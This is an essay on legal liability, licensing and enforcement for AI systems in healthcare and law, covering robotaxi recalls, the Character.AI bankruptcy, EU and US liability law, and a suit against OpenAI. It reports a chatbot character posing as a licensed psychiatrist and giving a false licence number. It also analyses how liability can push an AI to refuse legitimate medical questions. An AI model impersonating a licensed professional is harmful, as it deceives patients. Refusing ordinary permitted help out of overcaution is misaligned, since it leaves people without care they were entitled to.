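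Silvertooth (2026), in *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, warns doctors that they have probably clicked through an agreement in which the vendor already decided which responsibilities belong to the doctor. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026) points out that clinicians sign AI-written notes that the vendor disclaims, and that these notes may later be evidence in a malpractice suit. NSO advises buyers to bargain for indemnification by the developer, adequate insurance, information for monitoring the system, and the removal of disclaimers in the terms of use. A large hospital group may get all of these, but a doctor with a small practice probably cannot. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that vendors may resist broad indemnities, especially when they use a customer's data to improve models for others.

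Critics can fairly object that the AMA is protecting its members. Medical Economics reported that, well before the brief, the AMA had promised to keep pressing for limited physician liability for AI. The AMA also opposed a 2022 federal proposal on discrimination by clinical algorithms, according to its own account of its principles. The final rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such discrimination, which is a modest demand. By contrast, the Federation of State Medical Boards kept responsibility on the doctor even when an employer supplies the AI (Payne, 2024, *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*).

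Hospitals and device makers also favour their own side, as the AMA does. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI performs, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If all three groups got their way, there might be nobody watching for the error on day 15.

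The October brief is easier to defend than the liability shield that the AMA requested in November. The brief leaves doctors responsible for what they can control, but the shield would protect a physician who used an AI product "as intended", and the vendor could largely decide what that means. If the vendor's instructions require a doctor to check every output carefully, any doctor who misses an error may lose her protection for using the product wrongly. If they require only that a doctor approve each output, one who approves 900 in a shift might keep it. The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Legislators could make the shield depend on both, so that a patient who loses the right to sue the doctor still has a company that can pay and the evidence to sue it.

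## Fines, suspension and revocation of an AI system

A board that licensed AI systems would need the power to take a faulty version out of service, because a malpractice verdict compensates the patient but does not do that. Penn LDI lists the powers that Bressman and colleagues would give such a board. It would receive complaints, and could put a system on probation, require a patch or extra safeguards, and suspend or revoke the licence. It would also keep a public database of disciplined models and the plans for correcting them. The list does not mention fines, although the matching list for doctors does.

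### Probation, patches and a public record

A doctor on probation may change her habits because somebody is watching, but monitoring an AI system doesn't change its weights. Probation for an AI system therefore protects patients only through the extra checks it brings. For example, if a version sometimes writes "daily" instead of "weekly" on methotrexate prescriptions, the board could order the hospital group to have a pharmacist read every methotrexate renewal for a month and report the errors.

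Correcting one fault in an AI system can cause others, whereas a doctor sent on a prescribing course is unlikely to become worse at treating broken wrists. The quickest patch for the methotrexate fault is an instruction never to write "daily" for that drug. But a few cancer treatments use daily methotrexate for several days at a time, and the patched system might get those wrong. If the developer retrains the model instead, answers unrelated to methotrexate may change. A board that orders a patch should also order tests on the prescriptions that went wrong, on other weekly drugs and on a broad sample of ordinary cases. Because these tests take time, the board could require a crude safeguard within a day and a properly tested correction later.

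Unlike the National Practitioner Data Bank, the database of disciplined models would be open to patients. It would also be more useful to hospitals, because a report might concern the AI version currently answering their own patients. Each entry would have to show whether it concerned a version or a single deployment, and should carry over to later versions until the developer shows that the fault is gone.

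### A fine for each violation

Software owns nothing, so a company has to pay any fine. Utah's AI disclosure law shows how hard it is to set the amount. According to Sheppard's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted At Mental Health Chatbots And Generative AI* (2025), providers in licensed occupations must disclose their use of generative AI in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that collect health data and give medical advice. The state can impose an administrative fine of up to $2,500 per violation and can also go to court. As of 2025, the law was due to expire in July 2027.

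Suppose an update deletes the disclosure from the hospital group's message service, and 200,000 patients have five conversations each before anyone notices.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Each patient | 200,000 | $500 million |
| The release of the faulty update | 1 | $2,500 |

At a maximum of $2,500 per violation, a doctor who forgot the disclosure at all of her 2,800 visits in a year could owe up to $7 million. That would ruin her, but her caseload keeps the total near what a court might award. With copied software, the number of violations could be almost anything, and the fine for each can be any amount up to the maximum, so the regulator has to decide the penalty at its own discretion.

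A sensible regulator would start with how much the company gained and how likely it was to get caught. If leaving out the disclosure earned the company 10 cents a conversation, it gained $100,000 from a million conversations. If regulators detect one such lapse in five, a fine of $500,000, or 50 cents a conversation, would cancel the expected profit. The regulator could then raise the fine if patients suffered harm or the company hid the problem, and lower it if the company reported itself the same day.

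Utah's regulators should publish such a method before they need it. Without one, two companies with the same lapse could pay very different amounts, and a small company facing a theoretical $2.5 billion fine might accept any settlement, even with a good defence. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, but a company would learn what that limit is only after a long court case.

Sheppard describes a safe harbour that protects a provider whose AI clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. The hospital group could have avoided the whole problem by adding a few lines of text to meet this requirement.

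### Suspending a system that a million people use

Within minutes, a company can stop every copy of a model that it runs, so suspending software is far quicker than suspending every member of a human profession. But suspension also takes care away from everyone the system was treating well.

In the earlier methotrexate example, the service injures 50 patients in 40 days, or 1.25 a day. If it answers a million patients a day, a full suspension prevents 1.25 injuries a day but leaves a million patients without an answer. The suspension would do more harm than good if going without an answer seriously injured more than one patient in 800,000, which seems quite possible when some of the messages describe the first signs of a blood clot. Stopping only the 1,000 daily methotrexate renewals prevents the same injuries, and does more harm than good only if losing a renewal injures more than one patient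 in 800.

| Measure | Answers lost each day | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the whole service | 1,000,000 | An off switch | Urgent messages go unanswered |
| Stop methotrexate renewals | 1,000 | Software that can separate them from other requests | Misses the same fault in other weekly drugs |
| Have a pharmacist check those renewals | None | About 50 hours of work a day, at three minutes each | The pharmacist may miss errors |
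| Return renewals to the previous version | None | An old version that still runs | Brings back the old version's faults |
| Move the service to a reserve | Depends on the size of the reserve | Staff or a second model, ready in advance | Costs money on every day that nobody needs it |

The narrow limits work only if the board knows how far the fault extends, which it may not know on the first day. For example, the version might treat every weekly drug as a daily one. The board could stop all renewals at first, have experts test the version on other drugs overnight, and then allow renewals of the drugs it handles correctly.

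A hospital may want to roll back to the previous version because it has already used that version with patients, but a rollback also undoes any fixes in the update. Suppose the new version catches five diabetic emergencies a day that the old one missed. A complete rollback would prevent 1.25 methotrexate injuries but bring back the five missed emergencies. The hospital would do better to use the old version for renewals and the new one for messages. It can do this only if the developer still offers the old version, because a hospital that reaches a model through the developer's servers has no copy of its own.

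Reserve capacity is the most expensive protection. To cover 2% of the hospital group's messages, clinicians would have to answer 20,000 a day. At six minutes for each answer written from scratch, that is 2,000 hours of work, or 250 clinicians on duty. The group would also need a way to identify the most urgent 2% without the suspended model.

A second model from another developer would cost much less to keep ready, though it might share some of the first one's errors. The hospital would have to test it on its own patients beforehand and send it a small share of real messages, so that it wasn't switching to software nobody had used for a year. Other hospitals may have chosen the same reserve. If ten hospitals lost their main model on the same day and all turned to a supplier with capacity for only one, most of their patients would still be without the service.

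A board that discovers all this after the service has grown to a million patients has little practical power to suspend it. It would have more if it made a tested fallback a condition of the licence and raised the permitted number of patients only as the fallback's capacity grew.

### One software driver, many cars

Regulators of self-driving cars have already had to suspend a single AI system that drove a whole fleet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permit to the manufacturer, so its sanctions apply to every car the company runs in the state.

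On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy cars without a human driver. It concluded that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown it the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

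The suspension covered only California, and Cruise could still test its cars there with a safety driver at the wheel. But the same software drove Cruise's cars in other states, and two days later the company stopped its driverless service nationwide. In November, it recalled 950 cars to change what the software did after a crash.

Cruise later paid $1.5 million to federal safety regulators over incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false one. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the business, so these sums were probably a minor concern. Losing its permits and the public's trust did Cruise much more damage. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. A suspension can help end a business even if the company is able to regain its permits, although Cruise's costs and its rivals' progress also contributed.

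#### Recalls that arrive as updates

For a self-driving fleet, a recall usually means a software update, often one the company has installed before it files the paperwork. In December 2023, two cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted the pickup's path. Every Waymo car had the same fault until the company updated the fleet, whereas two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake about the same truck. Waymo filed a recall of 444 cars in February 2024. In May 2025, it recalled 1,212 over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

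A software update can reach thousands of cars overnight, but a regulator still has to check that it worked. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars whose software could cause them to drive past a school bus that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported repeated violations and said that some happened after Waymo had already changed the software.

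#### Notices to the manufacturer

A police officer who stops a driverless car for running a red light has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July, officers in California can instead issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, under rules announced on 28 April in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

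California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) says that the officer can tell the car's remote operator about the notice and leave it with the car's registration papers. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's behaviour put people at risk. If it doesn't, it may lose its permit or have it restricted. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the DMV as saying that it will investigate and decide what the manufacturer must put right. If the manufacturer cannot do so, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit.

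Wheelfront points out that the notice carries no fine, though many critics wanted one. A fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a company like Waymo. The notices are more valuable as evidence. If ten officers in different cities see the same illegal left turn, all ten notices concern one driver, and the DMV can order one correction. The weakness is that the notice reaches the DMV through the manufacturer. After its experience with Cruise, the DMV might have asked officers to send it a copy directly.

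#### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each self-driving vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity before it goes on the road. This is a company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, and it must show that it is of good repute, has enough money and is capable of the job. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself.

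Regulators can order the company to correct a problem or compensate people, fine it, or change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, and a manager the company has nominated can be liable too. These offences address the conduct that California alleged against Cruise more directly than a suspension does. The government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

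#### What medicine and law could borrow

A medical board could adopt much of this by requiring one named company to answer for each AI service, limiting the service to certain places or conditions, and treating a failure to report as grounds for suspension. It could also let pharmacists issue notices of errors, as traffic police now do in California. A pharmacist who received a prescription for daily methotrexate would notify both the company and the board, and the board would soon see whether other pharmacists had reported the same error. According to Inside Global Tech, manufacturers must also tell emergency crews how to remove a car from the road, and a clinic needs equally clear instructions for switching an AI off.

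But notices would reveal far fewer medical errors than driving errors, because anyone on the pavement can see a car run a red light, while a missed cancer may stay hidden for years. When a robotaxi service closes, passengers can take a taxi, and a parked car is usually safe, although Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while trying to park. When a medical system is suspended, a patient halfway through a change of treatment needs somebody to take over.

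Suspending an AI legal adviser can leave a tenant without help the day before a court deadline. When human lawyers are suspended, they generally have to notify their clients and hand over their clients' files, and a court can appoint another lawyer to look after the practice. An AI legal service could keep each client's documents and deadlines in a form that another adviser can read, and its licence could require it to rehearse the handover.

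### Copies that a revocation cannot reach

An open-weight model is harder to track than Cruise's cars, which were large and registered, because its weights are a file that anyone can copy. If a board revokes the model's licence, hospitals will stop using it because they have their own licences and insurance to protect, but people who already have copies can keep running them at home. Revocation can still stop most of the dangerous uses, since the most dangerous ones need a hospital or pharmacy.

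A developer could avoid restrictions on a model by releasing a slightly altered version under a new name, or by selling the business. The board could require every applicant to declare which earlier models its system came from, and apply any restrictions on those models to the new system until tests show that the fault is gone. This would depend on honest declarations, so a false one should be grounds for revocation.

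### Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI

A regulator also cannot revoke a licence that an AI never had. Pennsylvania's medical board faced this problem with Character.AI, where people create and talk to AI characters. A state investigator searched the service for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He picked one called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

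The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) recounts an investigator's conversation with Emilie, an AI character. The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, Emilie replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. By 17 April 2026, users had had about 45,500 interactions with Emilie.

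The state sued the company, Character Technologies, on 1 May under the Medical Practice Act, which forbids people to practise medicine, or offer to, without a licence. A court can order an unlicensed practitioner to stop without proof that anyone was injured. This is useful in a case against a chatbot, because the state does not have to trace 45,500 people and find out how they used the advice. The Shapiro Administration asked for a preliminary injunction and invited residents to report other bots. It described the suit as the first of its kind announced by a governor.

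Another advantage of an older law is that most states already have one like it. Cohen, a lawyer quoted by TechTarget, expects other states to follow if Pennsylvania wins. Cohen also expects the company to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what users post. That defence has some basis, because a user created Emilie, according to the law firm Dechert. But the company's model, not the user, wrote the false licence number in reply to the investigator, and a court could reasonably treat those words as the company's own. The company might also argue that people know its characters are fictional, but this is harder to maintain when someone describes symptoms of depression and asks directly whether the doctor has a licence.

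Even a complete victory would have limited reach. Users have created more than 18 million characters on the service, so an order would have to cover every false doctor, not just Emilie. Other companies offer false doctors too. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that chatbots on five other websites also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a journalist asked.

#### The company goes bankrupt

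The court does not appear to have ruled on the injunction by early December 2026. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October but kept the service running. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually continue an action to enforce its safety laws, though it cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy process. If Pennsylvania had a $2,500 fine like Utah's and counted every interaction with Emilie as a violation, the maximum would be about $114 million, more than twice what the winning bidders have offered for the company's assets.

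*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names those bidders. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would get the brand, website, apps and AI models for just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. The bankruptcy judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

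Character Technologies had asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, the same models could keep serving the same users while many of the claims stay with a company that has sold almost all its assets. A register of disciplined companies might not help either, because a newly formed buyer would have no record to check. In *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, Constantin (2026) reported in November that the only bidder disclosed by then had existed for one day when the company picked it.

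Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court what they would want from any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that their conditions include the removal of characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or lawyers. The attorneys general also warned that a buyer could reverse the company's restriction on open-ended chats for minors, because it was voluntary. Smirks and Pangs has promised in a press release to maintain the existing safety standards, but that promise is much weaker than a court order would be.

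The states also want users to have a chance to delete their data before the sale. This condition is fair to people who told a chatbot about their mental health, but it could make enforcement harder because those conversations may be the only record of what the chatbots posing as doctors advised. The judge could let users delete their chats from the service but order that a sealed copy be kept for the pending cases.

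The sale is also an opportunity to remove the false doctors, because the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, needs the judge's approval. If the judge made this a condition of the sale, the buyer would have to comply from its first day as owner, even if Pennsylvania's own case took years. Disney's licence would need a separate condition.

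## Making the developer accountable

If a new version of a medical AI writes "daily" instead of "weekly" on methotrexate prescriptions, a hospital can protect its own patients with a dose check. Only the developer can correct the version for every hospital. The argument for holding developers responsible has three premises:

- The developer's training shapes the behaviour that all copies share.
- The developer can correct a fault once for everyone.
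- The developer earns more as more copies run.

The developer should therefore pay for faults that all copies share, but not for an error caused by one patient's corrupted record.

The conclusion also depends on the principle that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which lawyers associate with Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The first two premises suggest that the developer could have avoided it most cheaply. The third is about fairness and who will have the money.

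### Three cases that strain the argument

Suppose a software company fine-tunes a general-purpose model to renew prescriptions and sells the result to hospitals. The original developer now shapes only part of what the copies do, and experts can measure how much by running both models on the same cases. If the original model writes "daily" instead of "weekly" in 0.2% of methotrexate renewals and the fine-tuned model does so in 1%, roughly a fifth of the fine-tuned model's errors probably came from the original. The original developer can correct its own model, but hospitals won't benefit until the software company fine-tunes the corrected version.

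The original developer may also earn little from each patient. At one cent an answer, a customer whose service sends a million answers a day pays the developer $3.65 million a year. One bad update that injured 50 patients, as in the earlier example, would cost about $21.7 million, or about six years of income from that customer. Other customers' payments could cover the loss, but those customers may be running the same faulty version.

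The developer of an open-weight model shaped every copy but cannot correct the ones people have already downloaded, and it may earn nothing from them directly. Its lack of control after release could be a reason to excuse it. But the developer knew before release that it could never recall the weights, which is a good reason to expect more testing beforehand. I think the argument for expecting more testing is better for faults that ordinary testing would have found, and the argument for excusing the developer is better for harm that depends on what someone else later did to the model.

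Finally, a developer's documentation might forbid prescribing without a pharmacist's check, and a hospital might do it anyway. The developer should not be liable for every customer who breaks its rules. But if a written limit always protected the developer, every developer would write "not for medical use" and go on selling to hospitals. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can often tell that a customer is producing thousands of prescriptions. If it notices and keeps selling to that customer, the written limit should give it little protection.

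### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Under negligence law, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) favours this approach because it focuses on the people who design, test and maintain a system, whereas most AI regulation focuses on the technology. Negligence law rewards careful developers, but patients harmed by errors that careful testing misses get no compensation from them.

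Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so a developer can be held liable even if its staff worked carefully. It applies only if the court accepts that software is a product. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* let a product claim over a chatbot proceed. It also notes that a system that was safe at launch can change afterwards. A doctor's involvement can also protect the developer. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* describes doctrines that can break the chain of causation back to a manufacturer when a skilled professional stands between it and the patient.

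Strict liability in its purest form requires the developer to pay whenever the AI causes the harm, without proof of fault or even of a defect. The table applies all three to different causes of the same methotrexate error.

| Cause of the error | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer never tested weekly drugs | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays |
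| Careful tests missed the fault | Developer probably does not pay | Developer pays if the version counts as defective | Developer pays |
| Nobody could have found the fault at the time | Developer does not pay | Developer usually does not pay | Developer pays |
| The hospital's instructions changed weekly drugs to daily | Developer usually does not pay | Developer usually does not pay | Depends on whether the rule covers harm caused by customers |

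The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the choice between these two rules also affects how much of a risky activity people do. This matters a great deal for software that a company can copy at will. Suppose a carefully tested model still injures one patient in every 100,000 renewals. At $433,000 an injury, the expected cost is $4.33 per renewal. Under negligence, the careful developer pays none of this, so it can profitably sell renewals that are worth less to patients than the expected cost of the injuries. Under strict liability, it would have to charge at least $4.33 to cover that cost, which is more than the $4 Doctronic charges.

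### Professional duties for the people who build AI

Courts judge doctors and lawyers by a somewhat different standard from drivers. In malpractice cases, courts largely accept the customary practices of competent professionals, even where those practices differ. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) asks whether the people who build AI models should have the same protection. It suits work that is essential to society, can cause severe harm, and is subject to legitimate disagreement among experts.

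Choi argues that courts should, for now, hold AI's makers strictly liable because AI is still an "interloper" that society could manage without. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online law journal, agrees that strict liability is the best standard for the near term. Once AI work is part of ordinary life, Choi would apply the malpractice standard where experts still disagree, and ordinary reasonable care where they have settled on baseline standards.

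The first stage may be short, because a service that answers a million patients a day is no longer an interloper to the patients who have no other doctor. The malpractice standard also works badly when only a few companies do the work. If four developers train the leading models and none of them tests its model separately on drugs taken weekly, then omitting that test is the professional custom, and a court that deferred to custom would find no malpractice.

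Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, goes further and proposes licensing the engineers themselves. Under the plan, described in an abstract that Schneier (2024) quotes in *Licensing AI Engineers*, engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, would work together on technical standards for each field, and would police their own profession. This is meant to take some control over design away from companies. Sharma thinks Choi's change to the standard of care would do little without professional institutions and a change in engineers' culture.

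A licence is most valuable because it lets an engineer say no. If a manager wants to skip the tests on weekly drugs, a licensed engineer can refuse to approve the version, and the company cannot ask someone without a licence to approve it instead. An unlicensed engineer who objects risks her job and has no profession to support her.

It is harder to say which engineer should answer for a faulty version. A civil engineer who seals the drawings for a bridge can check the calculations, but hundreds of people may contribute to a model, and none of them chose the numbers in its weights. A licensing law could require one senior engineer to sign for each release. The patient's lawyer and the licensing board would then know whom to hold responsible, and the engineer would risk their career by signing for a faulty version.

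But if the developer released a version every month, each signature would cover about 30 million answers from the night-time service alone. The engineer could not pay for 50 serious injuries. If the board revoked her licence, the version she had approved would keep running until somebody else stopped it. With only twelve releases a year, her record would also give little evidence of whether she was careless or unlucky. She could easily become another moral crumple zone, this time for the whole company. Licensing engineers therefore gives the law one accountable person, but the problem of scale remains because each of her signatures covers so many answers.

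Common technical standards could even make correlated errors more likely, because engineers who all train models in the approved way may all leave the same gap. Sharma also considers the risk of protectionism, a familiar problem in medicine. Engineers may also not want licences. The United States introduced a licensing examination for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

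### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the software's developer as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anybody was careless.

In the methotrexate case, a patient in France could ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the version was defective. The court could also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the patient had shown that the defect or link was likely. The developer could try to rebut either presumption.

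Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes responsible as a manufacturer. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable uses, so a developer cannot rely on a disclaimer that it knows hospitals ignore. Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier provides it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Courts may find it hard to decide whether a large company that gives away model weights to attract customers is acting commercially.

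A developer is generally not liable for a defect that arose after the product went on sale, unless the defect came from an update under the developer's control. If an update substantially modifies an AI system, the modified system counts as a new product from that date. A model released in November 2026 could therefore start under the old rules and come under the new ones after its next major update.

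Developers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence in some cases. AI companies will often be tempted to use it, because nobody can fully explain why a model behaves as it does. The defence should fail in the methotrexate case, because testing the model on drugs taken weekly would have revealed the error.

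Another uncertainty is whether bad advice is a defect. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to relieve pain by leaving grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court ruled that incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information too. The patient would reply that the software produced the wrong dose because it was itself faulty. This argument is especially convincing if the AI wrote the prescription.

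The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A tenant who loses money because an AI missed a court deadline would have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

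### Bills in the US Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law. The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But existing law may not make them liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who pays when an agent goes rogue, or on how careful a developer has to be. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, and leave nobody legally responsible (Stanciuc, 2026).

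Several bills would fill that gap in different ways. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim against developers for defective design, failure to warn and similar faults. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a design could count as defective because it was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define. A foreign developer would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. This would help patients injured by a foreign company's service but do little about weights that Americans have already downloaded. The act would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* describes as a potential due process problem.

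Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act of October 2026 is stricter. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy resembles negligence law, because it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that this bill also covers operators of AI agents and includes criminal liability.

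The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This plainly covers an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, but it is less clear whether a patient whose hospital chose the model would be a third party. Jacobs also promised civil penalties and described the plan as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In contrast, a Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws, though it would also have given AI companies a duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

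Other proposals would reduce developers' liability as a reward for good behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this the "carrot" and gives outside audits and disclosure as examples of what might earn it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits if they publish information about their models, while doctors and lawyers who use AI would stay liable to their patients and clients. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports Daniel Kokotajlo's objection that a company could keep its specifications secret by accepting liability. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, advised on the bill and tentatively endorsed it. A more serious problem for patients is that disclosure may not help the doctor. If the developer publishes a long document that mentions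 trouble with weekly drugs, a doctor with three minutes per prescription will probably not have read it, but she would be the one the patient could sue.

### Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024 and later became unhappy with the terms (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*). According to the complaint, quoted in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, ChatGPT helped her draft a motion to challenge the settlement, then 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. When the court refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT to start another.

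Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. The judge had not ruled by June, according to the software company JetStream Security.

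OpenAI's answer is true in the sense that ChatGPT has no licence and cannot be a member of the bar. But laws against unlicensed practice exist to deal with those who do a lawyer's work without being lawyers. A better defence might be that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and decided what to file. A book of legal forms can also help someone bring a hopeless case, although it does not produce new arguments for Dela Torre's particular settlement.

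A victory for Nippon would affect far more than one settlement, because the same model answers legal questions for everyone else on ChatGPT. OpenAI might respond by having ChatGPT refuse to draft any court document. That would spare companies like Nippon some expense, but tenants who cannot afford a lawyer would lose help.

OpenAI both trains ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so Nippon's case will not show how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and a hospital that bought its model.

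### Overcautious products, small developers and careless hospitals

Liability can make an AI too cautious. Suppose 10,000 patients a day describe symptoms that might be a blood clot. If the AI answers all of them, it makes one mistake that seriously injures a patient. If it refuses all of them, ten patients put off seeing a doctor and suffer the same injury. A developer that pays only for wrong answers would save $433,000 a day by refusing, while patients would lose ten times as much. Hospitals and regulators can reduce this problem by measuring refusals as well as errors, and by setting a maximum refusal rate in the contract or licence.

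The Institute for Law & AI replies to a broader version of this objection, that strict liability would discourage innovation. It points out that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, which the developer of a valuable product ought to be able to afford. But a developer does not receive all the value it creates. A renewal that costs $4 may save a patient a day's wages and a long drive, and none of that saving helps the developer pay claims.

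Human competitors also have an advantage if they pay only for negligence. Suppose doctors injure one patient per 50,000 renewals, twice the AI's rate in the earlier example, but have to pay for only a third of those injuries. Their liability comes to about $2.89 a renewal, compared with $4.33 for the AI, so strict liability for the AI could steer patients towards the more dangerous option. A fund that compensated patients without proof of fault, whoever had treated them, would remove this distortion. New Zealand has long run such a scheme for injuries caused by medical treatment.

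Small developers have a different problem, because a claim for $21.7 million that a large company could absorb would bankrupt many of them. Dean Ball, who has drafted a federal statute on AI, makes a related complaint that a patchwork of state rules on how developers build models is a particular burden on start-ups and open-source communities. Legislators can reasonably excuse small companies from some paperwork, but an overdose is just as harmful when it comes from a small company's model. The EU's directive has a good compromise, under which a manufacturer that uses a small company's software as a component can agree not to recover the cost of a defect from that company. The patient can still claim against either of them.

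Hospitals may stop being careful if developers pay for every injury. A dose check that costs a hospital $50,000 a year could prevent all 50 methotrexate injuries, but a hospital that never has to pay for them saves money by skipping the check. The AI LEAD Act could encourage this. According to Barnes & Thornburg, deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent.

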